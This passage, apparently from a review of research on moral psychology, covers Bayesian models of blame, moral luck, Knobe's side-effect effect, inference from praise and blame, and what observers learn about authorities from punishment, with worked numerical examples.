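The published version adds the agent's causal role. A simulation removes the agent, runs the physics again and estimates whether the patient would have burned anyway. In the first experiment, 46 people compared pairs of clips and said which agent was worse. They chose the one who made more effort 79 percent of the time, though in one of the 11 pairs only 26 percent did. In the second, 41 people rated 17 clips. Effort and causation together produced predictions that correlated with the average ratings at 0.91, and effort mattered much more than causation. (The effort figures in this test came from another group's ratings, which themselves correlated with the simulated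 force at 0.91.)

A rival model based only on visual features did about equally well overall, although it needed nine parameters instead of three, and it was the best model for 18 of the 41 people. The experiment therefore shows that an inference about desire is enough to explain the average verdict, but not that every observer makes that inference.

### Moral luck

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for judging agents differently because of results the agents didn't control. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 90 percent of people polled reject moral luck as an abstract principle, but a 2014 study by Heather Lench and colleagues found that luck still affected people's judgments of particular cases.

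People who blame a driver more after a collision may be less inconsistent than they seem, because a bad result is often evidence of carelessness. Suppose one driver in five is careless, and careless drivers hit someone on 1 trip in 100, while careful drivers do so on 1 trip in 1,000. The probability that a driver was careless rises from 20 to 71 percent after a collision and stays just under 20 percent after a safe trip. An observer who blames only carelessness should therefore still blame drivers who hit someone more, on average, than drivers who did not.

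Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe made a related argument in 2010. In their example, a father tells his small child to stay put, then leaves the child beside a full bath. If the child climbs in and drowns, people blame the father. But the drowning also shows that his belief that the child would stay put was false, and people think a false belief was less justified in the first place. To separate the effect of the false belief from that of the outcome, the researchers added an extra-lucky agent, who has a false belief but causes no harm. They found that the false belief raised blame more than the bad outcome did.

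Edouard Machery and Markus Kneer reached a partly similar view in 2019. When different people judged the lucky and the unlucky agent, they judged the unlucky one more harshly, largely because they thought he had been more negligent. When the same people judged both agents side by side, most blamed them equally. But in *Mental states*, a review of when observers use such information, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) point out that Kneer and Machery also found that severe harm led to stiffer penalties even after controlling for perceived negligence.

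In some cases, outcomes affect blame even though they give no evidence of carelessness. Guglielmo describes an experiment in which people punished a player for rolling a die. They punished more when the player intended a bad outcome, and also when the die produced one by chance. A bad roll is no evidence that the player rolled carelessly. The failed attempt in Cushman's stories raises the same problem. Jenny wants to burn her partner and expects to succeed, so she has no innocent belief for the outcome to discredit. People still blame her less if the partner lets go and the attempt fails.

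The psychologist Mark Alicke proposed that harm, or dislike of the agent, makes observers want to blame, and that they then interpret the evidence to suit that wish. In a 1992 study, participants read about a man who crashes while speeding home and severely injures someone. He was hurrying to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents, depending on the version. Participants thought the man had more control over the accident when he was hiding cocaine.

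A defender of the rational account can say that someone who keeps cocaine at home probably also takes more risks on the road. That could justify thinking he drove carelessly, but it is a poor reason to think he had more control over a given crash. A better test is to tell observers what the agent meant. If they learn that a harm was an accident, their prior opinion of the agent should matter much less. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study by Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle in which strong American partisans learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason. This information reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. The partisans seem more like Alicke's motivated observer than a Bayesian one, unless they didn't believe the excuse.

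Dislike of an agent can also have a rational effect that looks much the same. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) described agents who chose between money for themselves and electric shocks for another person. "Good" agents demanded £2.43 per shock and "bad" agents only £0.40. After each choice, participants rated the agent on a scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy. Two of the agents had identical options and made the same choice on two thirds of the trials, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same choice made by different agents. The agent's character affected the ratings, and the consequences affected them more when the agent was bad.

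An observer could justify some of this. Suppose both agents deliver one extra shock for £5. The good agent has received about twice what he usually requires, while the bad agent would have done it for 40 pence. The same choice reflects different attitudes to the victim, which the agents' earlier choices reveal. Alicke's driver is better evidence of distortion, because the offending fact has so little to do with the judgment it changes.

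Both explanations also fit Cushman's data poorly. If a bad outcome made people attribute a worse mind to the agent, justifiably or not, they should also judge the act more wrong, since wrongness depends on the agent's mind, but they hardly did. Kupfer and colleagues raise this objection against accounts like Alicke's, but it applies equally to explanations based on inferred negligence. The results for the failed attempts and the die fit a simpler explanation, that people can think two agents had equally bad minds and still think the one who did the damage deserves more blame.

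### The chairman and the environment

An outcome can also affect whether people call an act intentional. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who heard this story, 82 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

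Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Only 23 percent said that this chairman helped the environment intentionally.

Psychologists call this the side-effect effect. The chairman would have started the programme for the profit alone, so the change to the environment is a side effect in both stories under all three formal definitions of intention. That matches most people's answers about the help but not about the harm. Cushman summarises Knobe's work as showing that people seem to treat the agent's foresight as enough to call a bad side effect intentional. Indirect intent in law, which covers the airliner bomber, treats near-certain harms similarly.

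Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that people also use the word "intentionally" to convey blame. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally suggests that he isn't to blame, so people who do blame him say "intentionally", whatever they think he planned. On this view, the ordinary concept of intention matches the formal definitions, and the odd answers come from pragmatic inference, meaning what a listener would take the words to imply.

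Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo (2010) instead explained the effect by the evidence that actions give about a person's mind. Breaking a norm is stronger evidence than following one, because most people follow norms regardless of what they want. The choice rule from the earlier examples shows why this matters. Suppose that the profit is worth 2 to the chairman and that, if he cares about the environment, helping it is worth 3 and harming it is worth −3. Doing nothing is worth 0, and β is 1. The numbers, including the priors, are invented.

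| The chairman's attitude | Prior | Posterior after he approves the harmful programme | Posterior after he approves the helpful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to protect the environment | 60% | 31% | 65% |
| Doesn't care | 35% | 59% | 34% |
| Wants to damage it | 5% | 10% | 1% |

If the chairman approves the harmful programme, it is much less likely that he cares about the environment. Approving the helpful one barely changes that likelihood, since nearly any chairman would do it.

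Knobe's chairman says in both stories that he doesn't care, which should leave the observer with the second row and nothing to infer. Uttich and Lombrozo can answer this obvious objection by saying that the two statements are not equally informative. Anyone might say he doesn't care about a side benefit he is getting anyway, but a man who says he doesn't care about a harm while overriding an obvious reason to avoid it shows how little that reason matters to him.

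Knobe concluded that moral judgment is part of the concept. In a later version of his view, observers compare the agent's attitude with the attitude they think a person ought to have. Observers think people should be somewhat against harming the environment, so a chairman who doesn't care is more in favour of the harm than he should be. They also think people should be somewhat in favour of helping it, so a chairman with the same indifference is less in favour of helping than he should be.

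Several findings help to separate these explanations:

- Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. Few then said that he harmed the environment intentionally, because they could say that he did it knowingly. This supports Adams and Steadman, since people who had another way to express their disapproval used it.
- Knobe also tried a story set in Nazi Germany, in which a company's plan would violate a racial identification law as a side effect. Most people said that the chief executive violated the law intentionally, but few said so about complying with it. Hardly anyone would blame him for breaking such a law, so an explanation based on blame doesn't cover this case.
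- Uttich and Lombrozo found the asymmetry for norms that have nothing to do with morality. Their own account predicts this. Knobe's can allow it only if the relevant standard is a norm of any kind.
- Later studies found similar asymmetries for other words, including whether the chairman "knew" about the effect or "decided" to bring it about. If people are using "intentionally" to convey blame, they must be using a good many other words the same way.

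On this evidence, norms of any kind affect people's answers, which counts against a purely moral concept of intentional action. The options offered also affect the answers, which suggests that the 82 percent overstates how many people think the chairman meant to do harm. The findings don't settle whether a broken norm changes what observers believe about his mind or only the standard they compare it with. One way to find out would be to ask people to predict his next decision. If they expect him to be more hostile to the environment after reading the first story than after reading the second, they have inferred something about him. If their predictions are the same, the norm has changed only how they describe what he did.

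It is safer for a modeller to estimate an agent's attitudes and plan separately from whether people would apply the word "intentionally". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do something like this when they allow blame for unintended outcomes but reserve praise for intended ones. Their rule would give the second chairman no praise for helping, which seems right, but it may overstate how much praise generally depends on intention. In studies that Kupfer and colleagues review, learning that an act was intentional raised blame for a bad act more than it raised praise for a good one, and praise depended more on whether the motive was selfish.

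### When observers use mental states at all

Nearly all of these experiments took place in large industrial societies. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) presented stories about wrongdoing to people in Los Angeles, a village in rural Ukraine, and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. People in every society gave some weight to intentions and other mental states, but those in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village gave them more. The weight also depended on the kind of wrong.

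Kupfer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People whose kinship ties determine whom they deal with have less use for a detailed reading of someone's motives, because they can't choose another partner. Groups that answer collectively for their members may find it easier to agree that A caused B's death than to argue over whether it was murder. People in some Pacific societies also hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts. This norm might discourage people from talking about intentions but not from privately inferring them, and a questionnaire couldn't distinguish people who don't infer intentions from people who just don't talk about them.

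People in small-scale societies still consider mental states when they judge others. Before Turkana cattle raiders in Kenya punish a man they accuse of deserting, they openly discuss whether he acted from cowardice.

The weight people give to mental states also varies within societies. Three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but outcomes still determine their views on punishment until about seven. Adults over 60 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, and they also infer more negligence. People who judge while doing another demanding task can still tell an accident from deliberate harm, but they give that distinction less weight and judge the accident more harshly.

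When studies gave participants equally clear information about intent for disgusting acts and harmful ones, mental states affected judgments of both about equally. Researchers had previously thought that violations of purity, such as food and sex taboos, were an exception in which intent mattered little.

Kupfer and colleagues explain this variety by proposing that observers look into an agent's mind when the gain in accuracy is worth the effort and the social risk, and then weigh what they find according to the circumstances. The review gives no formula, but an invented example shows the logic. Suppose that 90 percent of the people accused of a minor building offence are at fault, and that wrongly fining someone and letting an offender off each count as a loss of 1. Fining everyone has an expected loss of 0.1 per person, so a hearing that establishes each person's state of mind is worth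 at most 0.1. Now suppose that the charge carries a long prison sentence, a wrongful conviction counts as a loss of 100 and a wrongful acquittal as a loss of 20. Convicting everyone has an expected loss of 10 per person and acquitting everyone 18, so the hearing is worth up to 10. If holding the hearing is itself a loss of 1, only the second court should hold it.

Law often follows this pattern. Strict liability, which allows a conviction or a claim without proof of a guilty mind, is common for traffic and building offences, while serious crimes usually require such proof. Many places used to excuse a dog's owner for the first bite, assuming the owner couldn't have known the dog was dangerous, but have since made owners liable for the first bite too. Kupfer and colleagues think the same reasoning explains why people are more willing to make excuses for relatives than for strangers, although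 they note that few studies have directly tested whether people judge a relative's state of mind more kindly. People also weigh their own reputation, since others learn something about them when they condemn someone.

The account can fit almost any result unless someone measures the advantages and disadvantages of each rule beforehand. Kupfer and colleagues expect severe harm to push observers towards judging by outcomes, and severe punishment to push them towards examining the agent's mind, but a killing involves both. English courts usually consider what a killer intended, though they convicted a man who had taken LSD and killed his partner while believing he was fighting snakes. The account can explain either rule after the fact, by stressing the danger of punishing the innocent in one case and of excusing self-induced ignorance in the other. To predict which rule a society will adopt,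 researchers would have to measure those dangers independently of the rule.

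## What praise, blame and punishment tell a listener

People often hear a verdict on something they did not see. A colleague says a supplier is to blame for a late order, or a newspaper reports that a judge has sent a man to prison for ten years. Because people largely agree about what makes someone blameworthy, a listener can infer from the verdict what probably happened. The listener can also learn about whoever gave it, since a long sentence may indicate a serious crime or a vindictive judge.

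### From blame back to the facts

In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked people about a group project. Andrew worked on it with Amanda and George, the group got a failing grade, and Andrew blamed George more than Amanda. If asked who didn't try very hard, the natural answer is George, even though the story doesn't mention anyone's effort.

Davis and colleagues explain this answer with Bayes' rule. The listener knows roughly what leads people to blame one another, and asks which facts would have made Andrew say what he said:

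P(cause | verdict) ∝ P(verdict | cause) × P(cause)

In one example, the listener first thinks George and Amanda are equally likely to be the one who slacked. The probability that Andrew blames George more than Amanda is 0.8 if George slacked and 0.3 if Amanda did. After the listener hears Andrew blame George more, the probability that George slacked is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

If Andrew always blames one of them more than the other, these numbers also mean that he leans slightly against George. He picks the wrong person 30 percent of the time when Amanda is at fault, but only 20 percent of the time when George is. If he had blamed Amanda, the listener could have been a little surer that she was the one who slacked (0.78), because a verdict is better evidence when it goes against the judge's leanings.

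Fifty people read 15 stories of this kind, three for each of five possible causes of blame: ability, effort, knowledge, intention and social role. In one story, two friends bring snacks with peanuts to a picnic, a third friend, who is allergic, blames one of them more, and the participant has to say which one knew about the allergy. In another, two people miss a birthday party, and the participant has to say which one is the closer friend. On average, participants chose the expected person in 13.2 of the 15 stories, and a majority did so in every story.

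The question always told participants which cause to consider. Outside an experiment, the listener also has to work out which cause applies. A host may blame one absent guest more than another because that guest is a closer friend, knew how much the party mattered, or stayed away out of spite. If the listener then learns that the guest is the host's oldest friend, spite becomes a less likely explanation. The experiment shows that people know how each cause affects blame, but not that they can weigh several causes against one another.

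A listener's inferences should also depend on whether the speaker calls an action wrong or blames the person for it. In Cushman's welding stories, the outcome affected people's judgments of blame far more than their judgments of wrongness. So a listener who hears that Jenny did something very wrong should draw conclusions mainly about her mind, while one who hears that she deserves a lot of blame should also think it more likely that her partner got burned. Davis and colleagues used only praise and blame, so their experiments don't test this.

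### Praise for fetching a coffee

Davis and colleagues could use the stories to predict which person participants would choose, but not how confident participants would be. To predict confidence, the researchers needed a cause they could measure. In their next experiment, Nicholas walks from home to his office by way of a coffee shop and brings his colleague Matthew a coffee. Each map is a grid of 49 squares. Crossing a quiet square carries a penalty of 1, and crossing a busy one carries a penalty of 3.

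The model assumes that Nicholas deserves praise to the extent that he values doing Matthew a favour. An observer can't see that value, but the detour puts a lower limit on it:

value of the favour > cost of the actual walk − cost of going straight to the office

On one map, walking by way of the shop takes 23 units of effort and the direct route takes 13, so if Nicholas goes by the shop, the favour must be worth at least 10 units to him. Sosa and colleagues used effort in the same way to estimate how much an agent wanted to harm someone.

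Fifty people saw 48 maps and rated how much praise the walker deserved, from 0 to 100. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the extra effort of the detour, at 0.68 with the total effort of the walk, and at 0.93 with a weighted mixture of the two. For two walks that each took 15 units of effort, average praise was 30 when the shop was on the way and 64 when fetching the coffee accounted for 12 of the 15.

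Another 50 people then reasoned in the other direction. They saw two maps, learned that the colleague had given low, medium or high praise, and judged which route the walker had taken. To predict their answers, the model places the three labels at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of praise, allows for some error around each, and applies Bayes' rule with both maps equally likely at the start. Calculated from the published averages for 36 pairs of maps, the correlation between the mixture model's predictions and people's answers is about 0.84. Predictions based on the praise that the earlier participants had given did best, at about 0.87. This is good evidence for the basic idea that people interpret someone else's praise by considering what praise they would have given.

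But total cost predicted the answers of people who heard about the praise slightly better than extra cost did (0.82 against 0.78), whereas extra cost was the better predictor of how much praise people gave. In one pair of maps, the first walk has a total cost of 9, of which 8 is the detour, and the second has a total cost of 22, but the shop is on the way. People gave more praise to the first walker (59 against 47), yet those who heard that the walker had received high praise leaned towards the second map.

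Davis and colleagues suggest that inference takes more work. Participants had to find the direct route on both maps before they could compare the detours, and some may have compared only the lengths of the walks. The reversal depends on that one pair, and without it the two correlations are about 0.85 and 0.84. But near-equal correlations are still far from the 0.92 and 0.68 found for the praise ratings, which suggests that some listeners use a cruder theory of praise than the one speakers follow.

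### Blame in a group

Actions in a group are harder to judge, because what one person should do depends on what the others will do. In one scenario, three fishermen live too far apart to talk to each other. Each morning, each man either fishes or clears fallen trees from the only road to the village. His strength, from 1 to 3, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can remove. They share the earnings equally, but can sell their fish only if the road is clear. All three know how strong the others are and how many trees have fallen.

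Davis and colleagues first asked 50 people what one of the fishermen should do in various situations. A model of recursive reasoning predicted their answers well. In this model, a fisherman at the lowest level chooses at random, a fisherman at the next level chooses what would be best if the others chose at random, and so on. The model fit best with three levels above the random one.

The blame model uses this reasoning to decide how sensible each man's choice was, and adds a term for how much the choice mattered:

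blame = w₁ × (1 − P(a)) + w₂ × 1 / (N + 1)

P(a) is the probability that a man who reasoned this way would do what he did. N is the smallest number of other men who would have had to act differently for a change in his own action to bring about the best result. If changing his action could never bring about that result, this term is zero.

For example, three trees block the road, and Al, Ben and Carl have strengths of 2, 1 and 3 (the names are invented). The group can sell at most three sacks, either by sending Carl to clear the road or by sending Al and Ben together. If all three go fishing, Carl could have cleared the road alone, so his N is 0. Al would have needed Ben's help, so his N is 1. If Ben instead goes to the trees while the others fish, Al's choice becomes decisive, and Carl's does not. In the experiment, people blamed the man in Al's position more in this second situation and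 the man in Carl's position slightly less, although neither had done anything different.

The experiment on blame had 59 participants and 60 situations. Average blame correlated at 0.83 with the sense of the choice and its effect together, at 0.77 with the sense of the choice alone, and at 0.73 with its effect alone.

In the last experiment, participants learned whether each man had received low, medium or high blame, and filled in a missing fact, such as a man's strength or the number of trees. When everyone had gone fishing and the two weak men got most of the blame, participants inferred that there was one tree, which a weak man could have cleared while the strong man fished. When the strong man got most of the blame, they inferred that there were three trees, since only he could have cleared the road alone. The data come from 50 people and 36 situations. Another 40 people failed the attention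 checks, so the results describe people who managed to follow fairly demanding rules.

The full model again fitted best, but including how much an action mattered improved the fit only a little. In *Who went fishing?*, Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg had already analysed the same answers with a slightly different version of the model. How sensible the choice was correlated with people's inferences at 0.84 by itself, and adding the choice's effect on the outcome raised this only to 0.85. As with the coffee, listeners seem to leave out part of what influences speakers. They could therefore conclude that a man acted foolishly when he was only unlucky that his choice determined the outcome.

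Listeners can also learn more from an explanation than the speaker says. Suppose a student needed to pass both biology and chemistry to enter medical school, and she says she got in because she passed chemistry. A listener can infer that chemistry was the harder exam for her. People tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome requires several causes, and a normal one when any single cause would have been enough. *Inference from explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) found that people who knew how the causes combined could infer which was abnormal, and that people who knew whether the cited cause was normal could infer how the causes combined.

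The same patterns appeared whether "abnormal" meant rare or against a rule. A listener can therefore learn about a rule from a sentence with no moral words in it. If an office printer jams only when two people use it at once, and someone says it jammed because Anna used it, a newcomer may conclude that Anna wasn't supposed to use it.

### What a punishment says about the punisher

When universities dispersed and suspended protesting students in the spring of 2024, some observers concluded that the protests had violated campus norms, while others concluded that the universities' leaders were biased against the students' cause. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) argue that both groups may have reasoned correctly from different starting points.

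They apply inverse planning to the person who punishes. An authority can respond to an act by doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly, and weighs three consequences of each response p:

U(p) = selfishness × benefit to the authority − goodwill × harm to the target + care for justice × proportionality

The benefit is negative if punishing leaves the authority worse off. Goodwill is positive for an authority who wants to protect the target, negative for one who wants to hurt him, and near zero for an impartial one. Proportionality is highest when the harm to the target matches the wrongness of the act, and falls when the punishment is too harsh or too lenient. The full model also has constants that weight each part. A softmax rule then turns the utilities into a probability for each response.

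After seeing the response, the observer uses Bayes' rule to jointly update beliefs about how selfish, biased and concerned with justice the authority is, and how wrong the act was. The proportionality term links beliefs about the act to beliefs about the authority, because a severe punishment makes sense for a just authority only if the act was seriously wrong. The same punishment can therefore raise the observer's estimate of wrongness or lower their opinion of the authority.

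A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The three responses do 0, 1 or 2 units of harm. An act has a wrongness of 0 if it is harmless and 2 if it is serious. A just authority loses 2 for every unit by which the harm differs from the wrongness. A hostile authority ignores the act and gains 1 for every unit of harm. With β at 1, the just authority responds harshly to a serious act 87 percent of the time and to a harmless act 2 percent of the time. The hostile authority responds harshly to either 67 percent of the time. Three observers see one harsh punishment:

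| Observer's starting point | Probability that the act is serious | Probability that the authority is just |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority, unsure about the act | From 50% to 91% | From 90% to 86% |
| Thinks the act is serious, unsure about the authority | From 90% to 95% | From 50% to 54% |
| Thinks the act is harmless, unsure about the authority | From 10% to 20% | From 50% to 13% |

The observer in the top row learns mainly about the act, while the one in the bottom row learns mainly about the authority. The second observer is confident in his opinion of the act, so he finds it easier to believe that the authority is hostile than to change his mind.

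### Testing the model on imaginary societies

To control what participants believed beforehand, Radkani and colleagues invented societies with unfamiliar customs. In one, Paji finds Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was, how much Paji cared about justice, and how biased and selfish Paji was. They then rated these again for each of Paji's three possible responses.

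In study 1, 358 people read six scenarios. Some specified how wrong the act was, others specified whether the authority cared about justice, and one specified neither. When people believed the authority was just, they rated a punished act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than an unpunished one. When they believed it was unjust, the difference was about 0.7. Radkani and colleagues describe punishment by an unjust authority as failing to communicate wrongness, but about half of the effect remained. People apparently give some weight even to punishments by authorities they have been told don't much care about justice.

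People rated an authority who punished a clearly wrong act about 2.2 points higher on care for justice than one who let it go, but when the act was clearly harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.5 points lower. People who saw an authority do nothing about a serious wrong also inferred favouritism.

Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to five scenarios at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its predictions correlated with people's average final beliefs at 0.99 for wrongness, 0.90 for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.63 for selfishness. Much of that agreement comes from what people learned at the start of the scenarios, so changes in belief are a stricter test. Study 2 (535 people) made the authority an ally or competitor of the target in some scenarios, and study 3 (361 people) made punishing costly or profitable for the authority in some. The researchers kept the parameters fitted to study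 1 for both.

They also compared the model with simple regressions fitted separately to each belief. One set used only the harm to the target, and another added the cost or benefit to the authority. These are the correlations with changes in belief:

| Belief | Model, study 1 (held-out scenarios) | Model, studies 2 and 3 | Regression on harm, studies 2 and 3 | Regression on harm and self-interest, studies 2 and 3 |
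|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Care for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The figure for selfishness is low in study 1 because the authority neither gained nor lost anything by punishing, so there was little change to predict. The model's success in the later studies is more impressive because it predicted new people's answers in situations it had not been fitted to.

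However, the regressions are a weak comparison for the model. They only add up their inputs, so even the versions that included people's starting beliefs about the same trait can't represent how harsh punishment improves an authority's reputation when the act is wrong and damages it when the act is harmless. A regression that let punishment and prior wrongness interact would have been a fairer comparison. It would still have needed a separate set of parameters for each belief, whereas the model predicts all four beliefs with one set.

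Study 2 confirmed that a judge's leanings affect what people learn from the judge's decision. People learned more about how wrong an act was when an authority punished an ally or let a competitor go unpunished than when the authority acted as they would expect from the relationship.

In study 3, the model did not reproduce two patterns in people's judgments. People thought that an authority who acted against his own interest cared more about justice, whatever the act was. They also thought that an unjust authority was more selfish, even apart from any gain to him. People seem to treat selfishness and care for justice partly as opposites, but the model gives them separate weights. Radkani and colleagues suggest a future model should connect the two more directly. Participants also sometimes didn't believe the costs and benefits stated in the scenarios, and a few of the subtler effects appeared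 only when the researchers used participants' own estimates instead.

### The same four punishments in two societies

The model implies that people can see the same evidence, reason well and still not come to agree. Study 4 tested this with three groups, each of which started with different information about daxing and Paji:

- 57 people learned that daxing was harmful and wrong, but nothing about Paji's motives.
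- 52 people learned that Paji cared about justice, but nothing about whether daxing was wrong.
- 56 people learned that daxing was harmless, but nothing about Paji's motives.

Everyone then read that Paji had harshly punished four different people for daxing, on four consecutive days. The observer uses the beliefs formed after each punishment as the starting point for interpreting the next.

Radkani and colleagues treated the people who thought daxing was wrong and those who trusted Paji as one society. People who trusted Paji took the harsh punishments as evidence that daxing was wrong, while people who already thought it was wrong saw the punishments as proportionate, so Paji seemed just to them. Each group came to believe what the other had believed from the start. After the fourth punishment, the groups' average ratings differed by only 0.05 points on wrongness and 0.31 on Paji's care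 for justice.

The other society combined the same 57 people who thought daxing was wrong with the 56 who thought it was harmless. The people who thought it was harmless saw Paji take everything from someone who had done nothing bad, and concluded that he cared less about justice. They now trusted him less, so they had less reason to change their minds about daxing when he punished the next person. After four punishments, the groups were still 2.0 points apart on wrongness. They were also 1.7 points apart on Paji, though neither group had been told anything about him.

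Repeating the earlier example for four harsh punishments gives the same pattern:

| Observer's starting point | Act is serious, after four punishments | Authority is just, after four punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority, unsure about the act | 96% | 93% |
| Thinks the act is serious, unsure about the authority | 97% | 72% |
| Thinks the act is harmless, unsure about the authority | 30% | 22% |

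The sceptic in the bottom row would eventually be persuaded that the authority was just. A hostile authority would sometimes have chosen a milder punishment, so by the twentieth harsh one, he would be 95 percent sure. But if the hostile authority gained 2 from each unit of harm instead of 1, it would punish harshly exactly as often as a just authority facing a serious act. The sceptic's belief that the authority was just would then settle at about 9 percent, however many more punishments he saw, because more evidence helps only if the competing explanations predict different things.

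For the same reason, an authority who wants to persuade sceptics should do something that a hostile authority probably would not do, such as letting someone off for a different act that everyone agrees is harmless. If a sceptic sees this first, then with the original numbers, the four harsh punishments leave him 76 percent sure that the punished act is serious and 74 percent sure that the authority is just. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises authorities to make it clear that a punishment is proportionate and comes from concern for the person's long-term good, though she adds that this may not be enough when people strongly believe otherwise.

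Listeners can also come to agree with an authority who is wrong. The people who trusted Paji came to condemn daxing without any information about what was wrong with it. They would have done the same if Paji had been sincere but mistaken in his horror at a harmless custom. The model doesn't represent this possibility separately, because the wrongness that a just authority responds to is the same wrongness that the observer is trying to learn.

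Participants in each group read the story alone and never met, so unlike members of a real society, they couldn't argue or learn that others disagreed. Radkani and colleagues also note that all their participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and that people's stated beliefs may not match their behaviour.

Without any prompting from the experimenters, people in study 1 who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and a wish to punish rule-breakers, started out thinking that the authorities were more just and the acts more wrong. Those differences remained after participants saw harsh punishment of an act that was only somewhat wrong. In simulations with four more punishments, the gap persisted or grew.

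Nobody in study 4 thought better of daxing because Paji punished it, but punishment may have that effect outside the laboratory. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in an earlier paper with the same main title, cite a study of young adults and illegal music sharing. When the penalty was more severe, those who had never shared files judged sharing more unethical, while those who had done so judged it less unethical. To predict such a backlash, Radkani and colleagues would add observers who suspect that an authority benefits from suppressing acts that are right.

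### Learning morality from other people's verdicts

An observer learning what is wrong by watching others condemn and punish therefore needs a model of the judge as well as of the act. In Tan and Ong's cafeteria, Casey's complaint about Bailey's tray raised the visitor's estimate of the probability that a rule exists from 0.44 to 0.86. Suppose instead that Casey dislikes Bailey and would complain 45 percent of the time if there were a rule and 30 percent of the time if there weren't. The same complaint should then raise the estimate only to 0.54. A visitor who doesn't know about the dislike would still raise it to 0.86 and be far too confident that the rule exists.

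The observer has to consider the speaker's bias, among other things. Davis and colleagues point out that parents overpraise their children, so an observer learns less about a performance from a mother's rave review than from a stranger's. A speaker may also overpraise someone to encourage more of the same behaviour. A speaker who blames the wrong member of a team may be fair but mistaken about who did what. And when everyone already knows the facts, an observer can sometimes infer from a verdict what the speaker wants to change. After a school shooting in the United States, a commentator who blames the availability of guns probably wants different laws from one who blames the gunman's mental health.

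Hearing several judges helps only if they judge independently. In the group project, Andrew's report that George deserves more blame makes it 73 percent likely that George slacked. If a second person saw the work and reached the same view, this rises to 88 percent. If the second person is only repeating Andrew, it should stay at 73 percent. Davis and colleagues gave participants one verdict at a time and left conflicting or repeated verdicts for later research.

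An observer needs to know about an act to assess the person judging it, but also needs that judge to learn about the act. Joint inference avoids this circularity as long as the observer is already sure of something, such as that a few acts are plainly wrong or plainly harmless, or what a particular judge's record is. Without any such starting beliefs, the observer can explain every punishment equally well by a serious offence or a hostile punisher. If the starting beliefs are mistaken, even careful reasoning will lead to the wrong conclusion, and the observer will also come to distrust the people who could have corrected the mistake.

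The same applies to a program that learns from people's moral ratings. If it treats each rating as a direct measurement of the act, it makes the visitor's mistake about Casey and learns the raters' grudges and errors along with their values. If it models the raters instead, someone has to decide which of them it should trust at the start, and study 4 shows how much that choice can matter.

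## Actions and judgments chosen with an audience in mind

People deciding whether to punish someone usually know that others will draw conclusions from the decision. A headteacher may look indifferent if she ignores bullying, or cruel if she expels a pupil for a first offence. If she cares about her reputation, she has to consider how parents will interpret her choice as well as how it will affect the pupil. Researchers have modelled this using ideas from the study of conversation, in which speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them.

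### Saying "blue"

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes a speaker and a listener who reason about each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one object, and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

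The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and considers the rest equally likely. The speaker predicts this listener's response and favours words that lead to the right object:

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

Here s is the object and u is the word. L₀(s | u) is the literal listener's belief in that object after hearing the word, and C(u) is the effort of saying it. The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word, like β in the softmax rule. Finally, a pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

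L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Suppose α is 1 and all four words take the same effort. If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" always works with the literal listener and "blue" works half the time, so the speaker says "circle" twice as often. If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker uses them equally. When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", the results are:

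| Object | Literal listener's belief | Chance that a speaker who means it says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue circle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Prior expectations can outweigh this inference. A listener who already thought the speaker was twice as likely to mention the blue circle as the blue square would be 57 percent sure the speaker meant the circle.

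### Punishing in front of an audience

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, apply the same reasoning to punishment. They start with a punisher who ignores the audience and considers only the direct effects of an action on herself, on society and on the target. They then add a term for reputation:

U(a) = w₁ × effect on herself + w₂ × benefit to society + w₃ × effect on the target + w₄ × P(desired impression | a)

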